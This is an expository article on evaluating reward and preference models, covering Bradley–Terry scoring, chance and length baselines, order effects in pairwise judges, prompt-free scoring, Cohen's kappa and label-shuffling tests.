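# Null baselines and tests of dependence on annotator, source and length in reward and preference models

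## Preference models and three meanings of dependence

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two responses to a prompt people will prefer. Developers train it on recorded choices and then use its predictions in place of fresh human judgements, mostly to train chatbots. The chatbot writes responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces this training method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

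Since the chatbot learns whatever the preference model rewards, it matters what those rewards depend on. A preference model may agree with people because it has learned to recognise good answers, or because the people in its training data tended to choose longer answers or answers from a particular chatbot. Two kinds of check help distinguish these cases. A null baseline is the score a model would get if it lacked the information under test. A dependence test measures how the model's judgements vary with one feature, such as the annotator who made the choice, the answer's length, or its source (the model or person that wrote it).

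### From preference pairs to scores

The basic data are preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and an annotator has chosen one response and rejected the other. The annotator may be a person or a language model used in place of one.

Most preference models turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y). The probability that people prefer response A to response B is then

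P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The difference between the two scores is the reward margin, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the margin, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same result as scores of 103 and 101. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

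Training adjusts the model's weights so that its scores make the recorded choices probable. For each pair the loss is −ln σ(m), where the margin m is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 when the margin is 2, 0.69 when it is 0 and 2.13 when it is −2. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most effect on its weights. The procedure amounts to logistic regression on score differences, and it does not use the annotator's reasons. If longer responses were chosen more often in the training data, raising the scores of long responses lowers the loss, whatever the annotators' reasons for choosing them.

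*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and annotators have no effects of their own. The last assumption often fails. When half of the annotators prefer A and the other half prefer B, the best a model of the form r(x, y) can do is put the margin near zero and predict 50%, even if each annotator's choice is perfectly predictable.

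The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Evaluators compute it on held-out pairs, which the model did not see in training. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives half credit for a tie, so a model that scores every response the same gets 50%. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin, so a correct ranking by 0.01 counts as much as a correct ranking by 5.

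### Judges that read both responses at once

A model that scores each response alone gives it the same score whatever it is compared with, and the order of the two responses has no effect. Some preference models are instead pairwise judges, which are language models that receive the prompt and both responses in one input and pick the better response, sometimes with the option of a tie. A pairwise judge produces no separate scores, but the difference between its log-probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" can be used in place of a score margin.

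The order of the responses can affect such a judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports tests of several judges with the responses in their original order and then reversed. On PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, the judge RRM-7B scored 75.8 in one order and 29.6 in the other. The scores average 52.7, close to chance, and the gap between them means that reversing the order changed the verdict on at least 46% of the pairs. Tests of a judge's dependence on any other feature therefore have to use both orders, or position effects will mix with the effect under study.

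Pairwise comparison may also make a judge easier to distract. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open language models judge the same responses in two ways, by picking the better of two and by scoring each one from 1 to 7. They then had another model rewrite the rejected response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the responses directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately. In a second dataset, where both responses followed every formatting instruction, direct comparisons ended in a tie 2% to 7% of the time, while separate scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases. Those scores came from prompting general-purpose language models, however, so the 9% is weak evidence about models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

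### What a preference record can hold

Anthropic's HH dataset from 2022 contains little more than texts and labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but does not show who made which choice. No one can therefore use it to test whether a model depends on the annotator.

Two newer datasets record much more. One is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected at the end of 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, filled in a survey about their background, their values and the behaviour they wanted from a chatbot. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics they chose. In the opening turn, a participant saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from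 "Terrible" to "Perfect", which stored a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and gave two responses at each later turn. The dataset has 68,371 rated responses, each with a pseudonymous ID that links it to the participant's profile.

Some of PRISM's design choices limit later tests. The two responses in a pair come from different sources only in the opening turn. The researchers also told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from confounding the preferences, so the dataset covers a narrow range of lengths. Participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has one annotator, and a difference between two people's choices could come from their tastes or from what they asked about.

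Zhang and colleagues built a second dataset, Community Alignment, to address a different problem. If both responses in a pair express the same values, the choice between them reveals nothing about the annotator's values. The researchers had surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of the preferences people expressed. They therefore prompted a model to write several deliberately different responses at once. In experiments with a language model as annotator, chatbots fine-tuned on ordinary responses barely moved towards the target values, with win rates near chance. Fine-tuning on the varied responses raised the win rates to about 70–90%.

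| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

The overlap between annotators in Community Alignment is especially useful here because it shows how different people judge the same responses. The dataset is less useful for questions about source, because the candidate responses in a turn come from the same model.

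There are fewer comparisons than preference pairs because one comparison can yield several pairs. Choosing one response out of four implicitly ranks it above the other three, which gives three pairs, and four different slider scores give six. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on both datasets in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* and count about 57,900 pairs in PRISM and 137,000 in the balanced English part of Community Alignment. The metadata can also reflect how the researchers gathered the data, such as the recruitment wave in which an annotator joined. A model can learn these patterns even when they have nothing to do with the quality of a response.

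### Why accuracy does not show what a model learned

Suppose a preference model reaches 70% pairwise accuracy on a test set where annotators chose the longer response in 70% of pairs. A rule that always picks the longer response would also score 70%, and so might a model that ignores length and judges only the content. If the errors of the rule and the content-only model are independent, they agree on just 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and chatbots trained on them would turn out quite different.

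Razin and colleagues found that two types of reward model behaved differently despite nearly identical training. Both types used the same data, loss and starting language model. One computed the score from the network's internal representation of the response, and the other from the probability that the language model gave to the response's exact words, relative to a reference model. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, the second type lost accuracy more often, and they conclude that it relies more on superficial cues in the wording. On mathematics and code, it did as well as the first type or better. A single accuracy figure on the original kind of data could not have shown this pattern.

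*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration and later behaviour alongside accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of winning, that response wins about 70% of the time. Calibration does not show what the model relies on, because in the example above, a rule that gives every longer response a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated.

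### Association, sensitivity and gain

The claim that a preference model "depends on" a feature can mean three things, and each calls for its own measurement.

Association means that the model's scores correlate with the feature. The simplest measure is the average score of responses that have the feature minus the average score of those that lack it. This difference can mislead, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a model that penalises typos will score negative reviews lower, even if sentiment has no effect on its scores.

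Sensitivity means that a fixed model's output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays the same. Reber and colleagues define it as an average causal effect, the expected value of r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)), where y(1) and y(0) are versions of one response with and without the feature. Opposite effects can cancel out in this average. If adding the feature raises half of the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, the average effect is zero even though every score has changed. It therefore helps to also count flips, which are pairs on which the preferred response changes.

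Gain means that a model trained with the feature predicts held-out choices better than one trained without it. Measuring gain requires two trained models, whereas measuring association or sensitivity requires only one.

An invented example shows how dependence in one of the three senses can exist without dependence in another. A cooking website collects preference pairs from two annotators, Ana and Ben. Ana asks about baking and Ben about grilling. Both prefer the clearer recipe, and when two recipes are equally clear, both choose at random.

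- **Association alone.** A model reads the recipes but never the annotator's name. It happens to give every baking recipe two points more than a comparable grilling recipe. Both responses in a pair answer the same question, so the extra points cancel and do no harm. The scores still correlate with the annotator, because Ana's pairs are all about baking. Changing the name changes nothing, and knowing it would not improve the predictions.

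- **Sensitivity alone.** Another model does read the name. By accident of training, it breaks ties in favour of metric units for Ana and of cups for Ben. Changing the name on an equally clear pair flips the verdict. But the annotators choose at random on those pairs, so the model gets half of them right with or without the name. If metric recipes and recipes in cups are equally common in both people's records, the average score is also the same for both.

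- **Gain alone.** Now suppose that Ben becomes careless and clicks at random on many of his pairs. A developer uses the names during training to give Ben's records less weight, and then keeps a model that reads only the text. With fewer random choices in its training, it ranks new recipes better than a model trained without the names. Its output cannot change with the name, which is no longer an input, and its average score can be equal for baking and grilling.

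The last case is unusual because the name helps only during training. A model that predicts better because it receives the name at test time must also be sensitive to the name.

Statisticians have proved similar results for prediction models in general. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts a quantity Y by subtracting one feature from another, where the two features are identical and unrelated to Y. The prediction is always zero, and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling one feature breaks the match between them and raises the error to 3, so the model is sensitive to a feature that carries no information about Y. In another example, Y equals one feature and a second feature is a noisy copy of the first. The noisy copy correlates with Y but adds nothing for a model that already has the original.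 Preference data contain many features that overlap in this way, such as a person's country, language and choice of topics, so a model that loses one of them can recover much the same information from the others.

### Wanted and unwanted dependence

A model's purpose determines whether dependence is a fault. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. A personalised preference model should rank the two replies differently for different users, so its rankings need to depend on the annotator.

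PRISM also allowed a test of personalisation on the people who had supplied the data. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned a language model with a learned embedding for each participant, a set of numbers that the system places in front of the prompt. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and compared the models without knowing which was which. They preferred the personalised model to an untuned one and to one that received a description of them in its prompt. Its advantage over a pooled model, tuned on everyone's preferences together, was marginal. That last comparison measures gain, although for chatbots rather than reward models. The researchers point out that a pooled model can pick up some individual taste without any ID, since people with different preferences also tend to ask different questions.

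A general-purpose preference model's ranking of responses should not depend on the annotator's recruitment wave or on padding, meaning words that add nothing the user asked for. Length is harder to classify because some prompts call for longer answers. When a prompt asks for a detailed explanation rather than a date, a model that scores the longer answer higher may be responding to the detail.

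## What an uninformed model scores on preference metrics

The chance level of a metric is the average score of a model that guesses at random. An accuracy of 60% is modest if the chance level is 50% but good if it is 25%. The chance level depends on how many responses the model chooses from, how the evaluator counts ties and, for pairwise judges, how the evaluator handles the order of the responses. A rule that always picks the longer response is also uninformed, because it ignores the content, but it got almost 60% on a large set of human votes.

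### Pairs, ties and probabilities

A random guess between one chosen and one rejected response is right half the time, so the chance level of pairwise accuracy is 50%. Razin and colleagues define accuracy with half credit for ties, which leaves the chance level unchanged. If a model gives both responses the same score on a share t of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is t/2 + (1 − t)/2, which is 50% for any t.

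Some evaluators count a tie as an error, which lowers the chance level to (1 − t)/2, where t is the probability of a tie. *Evalet* (2025) did this in a test where a language model rated each response from 1 to 5. Two uniformly random ratings are equal 20% of the time, so guessing would score 40%. A judge that rated every response 4 would score 0%, because every pair would tie.

Ties can also push a real model below 50%. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge that rates one response at a time, and the model ranked only 43.77% of pairs correctly. The benchmark counts a pair as correct only if the right response gets a strictly higher score, so ties are a more likely explanation than a preference for wrong responses. With scores based on its token probabilities, which almost never tie, the same model ranked 66.81% of pairs correctly.

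Unusable outputs have a similar effect. If a judge's output is unreadable on 10% of pairs and the evaluator counts those as errors, guessing on the rest gives an expected accuracy of 45%. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a protocol for testing language-model judges, records unusable outputs separately from ties.

Some evaluations score the model's probabilities instead of its picks. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69 per pair, which is the natural reference for the Bradley–Terry loss. A model that guesses confidently, with margins of 2 or −2 at random, does worse, with an average loss of 1.13. With margins of the same size, a model that ranks 60% of pairs correctly still has a loss of 0.93. A model that ranks responses better than chance can therefore have a held-out loss above 0.69 because it is overconfident.

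### Choosing among several responses

A model that guesses at random which of N responses is the right one succeeds 1/N of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses four responses per prompt, one right and three wrong, so the chance level is 25%. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly to leave more room between guessing and a perfect score.

A model that assigns random scores will rank the right response above all three others more than 12.5% of the time, because all three comparisons involve the right response's score. If that score beats two rivals, it is probably high enough to beat the third. A judge that tossed a new coin for each of three separate pairwise comparisons would get (1/2)³, or 12.5%, because its comparisons would be independent.

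RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and its overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores. The 160 prompts on precise instruction following therefore count as much as the 475 on factuality. With so few prompts, models that guess would score from about 18% to 32% on instruction following. One reward model, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 72.5% overall but scored 35.0% in that domain, a little above that range.

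The Ties domain is scored differently. Its questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and part on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. With three right and three wrong answers, a random ordering ranks all the right answers first one time in 20. If guessing earned 5% on Ties, the chance level of the six-domain average would be about 22% instead of 25%.

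To compare metrics with different chance levels, an evaluator can rescale each score as (score − chance) / (100% − chance), which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. On RMGAP, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 69.97% on pairs and 49.16% when choosing the best of four. These scores rescale to 0.40 and 0.32, so much of the 21-point drop comes from the change of format.

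Chance rates also matter when measuring whether a reward model favors long responses. *PIKA* (2025), which presents synthetic training datasets, examined a reward model's choices among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The model picked the longest response for 30.8% of the prompts, about one and a half times the 20% (give or take about one point) expected if its choices were unrelated to length. The longest responses may also have been better, but the paper's conclusion that length is not the dominant factor should be read against that 20% baseline.

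Developers also use reward models to select training data, which requires comparing responses to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used each of six reward models to select the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of responses, then averaged annotators' helpfulness ratings of those responses on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would average 2.83, the mean of the whole pool. The reward models' selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. The models therefore achieved 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

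Pairwise accuracy cannot measure this ability, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves all comparisons within that prompt unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the model's average score for the other responses to the same prompt. Pairwise accuracy did not change, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

### Judges that see both responses

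A test for pairwise judges has to balance the order of the responses. *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark of how much judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions. In an early version, the correct response always came first, and most judges scored a perfect 1.000. The current version presents every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" scores 0.500.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses a stricter metric called consistent accuracy, which credits a judge for a pair only if it picks the better response in both orders. If a judge picks the first position with probability a, whatever the responses are, it is right with probability a when the better response comes first and 1 − a when it comes second, so its expected consistent accuracy is a(1 − a). This is 25% for a coin toss and 0% for a judge that always picks the first position. RRM-7B's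 accuracy fell from 75.8% to 29.6% when researchers reversed the order, so its consistent accuracy could be at most 29.6%.

An uninformed judge can also be perfectly consistent. If a model gives each response a random score and keeps that score when the responses swap positions, its consistent accuracy is 50%. The table compares four uninformed judges, and ties get half credit in the first numeric column.

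| Uninformed judge | Accuracy over both orders | Right in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for each verdict | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gives each response a fixed random score | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Calls a tie 90% of the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 50% | 0.25% | 81.5% |

The last judge is highly consistent because it nearly always calls a tie. For this reason, *mimeo* (2026), which used several language models as judges, warns against comparing order consistency with 50% when a judge can call ties. If a judge picks the first position with probability a, the second with probability b and a tie with probability t, its expected consistency by chance is 2ab + t². An evaluator therefore has to calculate the chance level for each judge from its rates of wins, losses and ties.

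The chance level can be even less obvious for repeated judgements. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel the techniques in mathematical proofs are, had each rater make the same 12 binary choices three times and counted how many of the 36 answers matched the rater's own majority answer for that choice. If a rater answers at random, at least two of the three answers to each choice match the majority, and all three match a quarter of the time. The expected number of matches is therefore 2.25 out of 3, or 27 out of 36. One rater had 28 matches (78%), which is about what guessing gives. The raters kept in the study had 33 to 35.

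Consistency is weak evidence that a judge is informed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated 29 evaluation tasks and found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed their verdicts about 14% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The judges were not guessing on most tasks, but a rule that always picks the longer response would never change its verdict.

### How far chance scores vary

An uninformed model rarely scores exactly its chance level on a finite test set. For n independent pairs, the standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 pairs and an expected accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, so about 95% of guessing models would score within 3.1 points of 50%. That margin is 9.8 points with 100 pairs and 1 point with 10,000. If a metric has no simple formula for its standard error, an evaluator can shuffle the preference labels many times and see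 how much the score varies.

Preference pairs are often not independent. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines human votes with questions whose answers a program can check. For the checkable questions, they drew five pairs from each prompt's set of responses. A model that misinterprets one prompt may get all five pairs wrong. If errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the margin of error for 1,000 pairs grows from 3.1 to 5.4 points.

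PPE also measures whether a reward model ranks chatbots in the same order as people do. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. Kendall's is the share of chatbot pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both are 1 for identical rankings and average 0 for random ones, but a random ranking of only a few chatbots can score far from 0. The standard deviation of Spearman's correlation under random ranking is 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of chatbots. With 20 chatbots, 95% of random rankings fall between about −0.45 and 0.45. With five, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the human ranking perfectly.

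The same caution applies to studies of which metrics predict success in training. Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a chatbot, then collected people's votes on the chatbots. Accuracy on the human-preference part of PPE predicted the votes best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. With nine reward models, two unrelated quantities would correlate more strongly than 0.67, positively or negatively, only about 5% of the time, so 0.77 would be unusual for a single comparison. But the researchers compared more than 70 combinations of metric and prompt type, which makes it more likely that at least one correlation would be this high by chance. The finding supports the use of accuracy, but nine reward models are too few to rank the metrics reliably.

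### Cohen's kappa

Two raters can agree often because both tend to give the same answer, even if neither looks at the responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a comparison of 19 language-model judges, gives the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater gives each answer. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

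Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If each picks the first response half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. If each picks the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which is nearly all of the observed 70%, and kappa is only 0.02 / 0.32 = 0.06.

A low kappa does not prove that the raters were careless. If the first response really was better in 80% of the pairs, two attentive raters would both choose it about that often, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. Randomising the order of the responses removes this ambiguity. When the chosen response comes first in half of the pairs and there are no ties, chance agreement between a model and the labels is 50%, however often the model picks the first response. Kappa then equals twice the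 accuracy minus 1, so it gives no information beyond accuracy.

### Human agreement as an upper reference

A perfect score is rarely a realistic target, because people disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 11 points even if the comparisons were independent. The researchers excluded choices marked "slightly better" from their main tests because those choices were so unstable.

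A model can match more than 68% of a person's recorded choices even when the person's self-agreement is only 68%. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability q, independently on each occasion. Two reports then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 68% when q is 80%. A model that always predicted the stable preference would match 80% of the recorded choices. If the person repeats the same mistakes, for instance because the same flashy phrase appeals to them each time, a model that learns those mistakes could score higher still.

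Some choices may not reflect a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from answers people give only because the task requires one, and from preferences they construct on the spot from whatever stands out. If 30% of the labels in a test set are effectively coin tosses, even a model that predicts all the others correctly scores 85% on average. Human agreement is therefore a practical reference for the accuracy a model can reach, and it works best when evaluators measure both on the same pairs.

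### Picking the longer response

Chance level is the expected score of a model that uses nothing in the responses. A more demanding baseline uses only one feature, such as length. The accuracy of a rule that picks the longer response is the share of pairs in which the longer response won, with half credit for pairs of equal length.

PPE includes such a rule under the name NaiveVerbosityModel. Its human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The dataset has 16,038 votes on 20 chatbots, and the accuracy figures exclude ties. The length rule scored 59.81% accuracy, beating five trained reward models, including the very large Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.56%, which is about 17 points above chance but only about 7 above the length rule.

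| Model | Accuracy on human votes | Spearman correlation with human ranking | Mean accuracy on checkable questions | Accuracy on MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56% | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.81% | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.28% | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.12% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.62% | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

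Picking the longer answer did worse on questions with checkable answers, where each pair has one correct and one incorrect response. Its mean accuracy over five tests was 0.46. It scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on the four tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science and instruction following. On the programming test, MBPP-Plus, it scored 0.31, which is probably too far below 0.50 to be sampling error. Picking the shorter answer would have scored about 0.69 on MBPP-Plus if few answers had equal length. Of the 15 reward models and judges that Frick and colleagues compared on this test, only Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B did better.

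A reward model that is less accurate than the length rule has not necessarily learned less. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on the human votes, yet its ranking of the 20 chatbots was almost the same as the human ranking. The length rule's ranking had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ranking, which is within the range of random rankings. Overall accuracy also does not show that the two make quite different mistakes. On the votes where the shorter response won, the Skywork model was right 54.50% of the time and the length rule 6.10%.

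The length baseline varies by dataset, so an evaluator has to compute it on the test set being used. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a preference test set in which the chosen response was the longer one in 58% of pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen responses in Anthropic's HH data are only about 2.87 words longer on average, and that length has limited influence there. That average does not show how often the longer response was chosen, because a few very long chosen responses could raise it even if the shorter response won most pairs.

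In some data, the length rule predicts preferences better than a rule based on the truth. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 18,891 choices between explanations of whether a person or an AI had written a text. When the text was AI-written and the two explanations disagreed, people preferred the one that pointed to AI in 50.8% of cases, so recognising the right answer would barely help a reward model predict preferences on those pairs. People's preference for longer explanations was stronger.

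Benchmark designers can also limit in advance how well a length rule can score. JudgeSense automatically checks its dataset and rejects a version in which length predicts the correct answer too well.

### Picking the response from the stronger model

When a dataset names the source of each response, a similar rule picks the response from the source that usually wins. If source A beats source B in a share p of their pairs, the rule's accuracy on those pairs is the larger of p and 1 − p. The evaluator should estimate the win rates on training pairs, because rates from the test set would overstate the rule's accuracy.

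Always picking the response from the higher-rated model can be only slightly more accurate than chance when the models are similar. In votes on the nine chatbots that Frick and colleagues trained and three unmodified Llama models, the chatbots' ratings on Chatbot Arena's scale ranged from 1152 to 1228. On the usual interpretation of that scale, the top model would beat the bottom one in about 61% of decided votes, and the rule would be right about 54% of the time, averaged over all pairs of models. The rule scores much higher on a dataset that pairs strong models with weak ones. If one model wins 75% of its pairs against another, the rule is 75% accurate on those pairs.

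Suppose a reward model identified the source of every response and always preferred the source that people rank higher. Its rank correlation with the human ranking of sources would be 1, even if it could not distinguish a source's good answers from its bad ones. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for rank correlations when the model may recognise sources, and accuracy on individual pairs is the better check.

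For PPE's checkable questions, both responses in a pair come from the same language model, so the source rule ties on every pair and scores exactly 50% when ties get half credit. The same holds for responses from a single turn in Community Alignment.

### Scoring without the prompt

A reward model can often rank two responses without knowing what the user asked. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RRM* that training may allow this because both responses in an ordinary preference pair are on topic, so the model never has to check whether a response fits its prompt. Features that do not depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, may be enough to lower the loss.

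An evaluator can easily measure the baseline by removing or replacing the prompt and scoring the same responses again. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical problems. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model picked one. Across four sets of problems, the picks were right 66.5% of the time on average when the reward model saw the question and 66.1% when it didn't. Without selection, the language model scored 64.4%, so about four-fifths of the small gain from selection remained when the question was removed.

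This result is less surprising for mathematics than it would be for conversation, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers and often reveals the task. The reward model had also learned to recognise correct solutions rather than human preferences. It still used the question when one was present, since replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed the scores much more than deleting the question. A high prompt-free score shows that the responses alone contain enough information to choose between them, but not that the model makes no use of the prompt.

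Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, paired the responses in two datasets with randomly chosen prompts and scored them with QRM-Llama3-8B, a general-purpose reward model. The reward margins stayed centred on their original values. The model had trained on both datasets, so it may have memorized some of the responses. Response pairs from outside its training data would give a better estimate of how much it relies on the responses alone.

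Mao and colleagues also propose splitting each margin into a part that depends only on the responses and a part that also depends on the prompt. They score the same two responses under many prompts, giving more weight to prompts that could plausibly have produced them. The prompt-free part is the number d for which the weighted average of σ(m − d) over those prompts is one half, where m is the margin under each prompt. In an invented example with three equally weighted prompts and margins of 3, 1 and −1, d is 1. If the real prompt is the one with a margin of 3, the prompt-related part is 3 − 1 = 2.

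Another solution is to design the test so that no rule that ignores the prompt can beat chance. For each item in RMGAP, Zhou and Li wrote four responses in different styles, and then four prompts that each make a different response the right one. One prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation for teenagers. A scorer that ignores the prompt, such as one based on length or source, ranks the responses the same way every time. It scores 50% on pairs, and 25% on choosing among all four because its top-ranked response is right for only one of the four prompts. The best of the 24 reward models reached 69.97% and 49.27%, so the best models do use the prompt, although they often miss what it asks for.

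RMGAP's third metric measures how often a model ranks the four responses identically under three wordings of the same request. Four responses have 24 possible orderings, so random rankings would all agree 1 time in 576, or 0.17%. A scorer that ignores the prompt would get 100%, so high consistency is informative only alongside accuracy.

### Predicting from an annotator's past choices

A personalised preference model needs a baseline that uses each annotator's habits. Suppose half of the annotators choose the longer response 80% of the time and the other half choose the shorter one 80% of the time. Applying one length rule to everyone gives 50% accuracy, while a rule that looks up each annotator's length preference gives 80% using only the lengths of the responses. Similar rules can use an annotator's preferred source or tendency to pick the first response.

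The history has to come from outside the test set. This matters especially in PRISM, where one set of ratings can yield six preference pairs. If some of those pairs go into the history and others into the test, the history may already reveal how the annotator rated both responses in a test pair.

Short histories also make the rule less reliable. The median PRISM annotator has 19 comparisons. Someone who prefers the longer response 60% of the time would appear to prefer the shorter one in about 19% of such histories, and the rule would average 56% accuracy on their later choices. With 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, this would happen in about 5% of histories, and accuracy would rise to 59%. A personalised model that reached 59% for this person might have learned only that they like longer answers.

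## Shuffling preference labels

Label shuffling reassigns preference labels at random, so they no longer carry information about the responses. An evaluator can shuffle the test labels and keep the trained model, to see what its existing picks would score by chance. Shuffling the training labels and training a new model instead shows what the training procedure produces when the labels contain nothing to learn.

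### How to shuffle preference pairs

Test-label shuffling is cheap because the model scores each response only once:

1. Record which response the model prefers in each test pair, and compute its accuracy on the real labels.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the chosen and rejected labels.
3. Compute the accuracy of the recorded picks on the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times, and see where the real accuracy falls among the shuffled ones.

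Training-label shuffling requires a full training run for each repetition:

1. Toss a coin for each training pair, and swap its labels on heads.
2. Train a new model on the result, with the same starting weights and settings as the original. If the developer used labelled data to choose a setting or a stopping point, repeat that choice with shuffled labels too.
3. Compute the new model's accuracy on the real test labels.
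4. Repeat with new coin tosses.

The general method is older than preference models. Ojala and Garriga (2010) studied it in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* as a test of whether a classifier has found real structure in its data.

Preference data need a coin toss per pair, to decide whether to swap the two responses, because they often have no label column to permute. With photos labelled "cat" or "dog", an evaluator can permute the labels. A preference dataset typically stores the chosen response in one column and the rejected response in another, so every row has the same implicit label: the response in the chosen column won. Permuting identical labels changes nothing, so every shuffle would return the real accuracy. Permuting the rejected column doesn't work either, because it pairs each chosen response with an answer to some other prompt.

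*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) adds noise to training data by swapping the two responses of each pair with a set probability. This operation is suitable for shuffling labels because a probability of 0.5 removes all the information in them. A probability of 1 would reverse every label, so a model trained on them would learn the opposite preferences.

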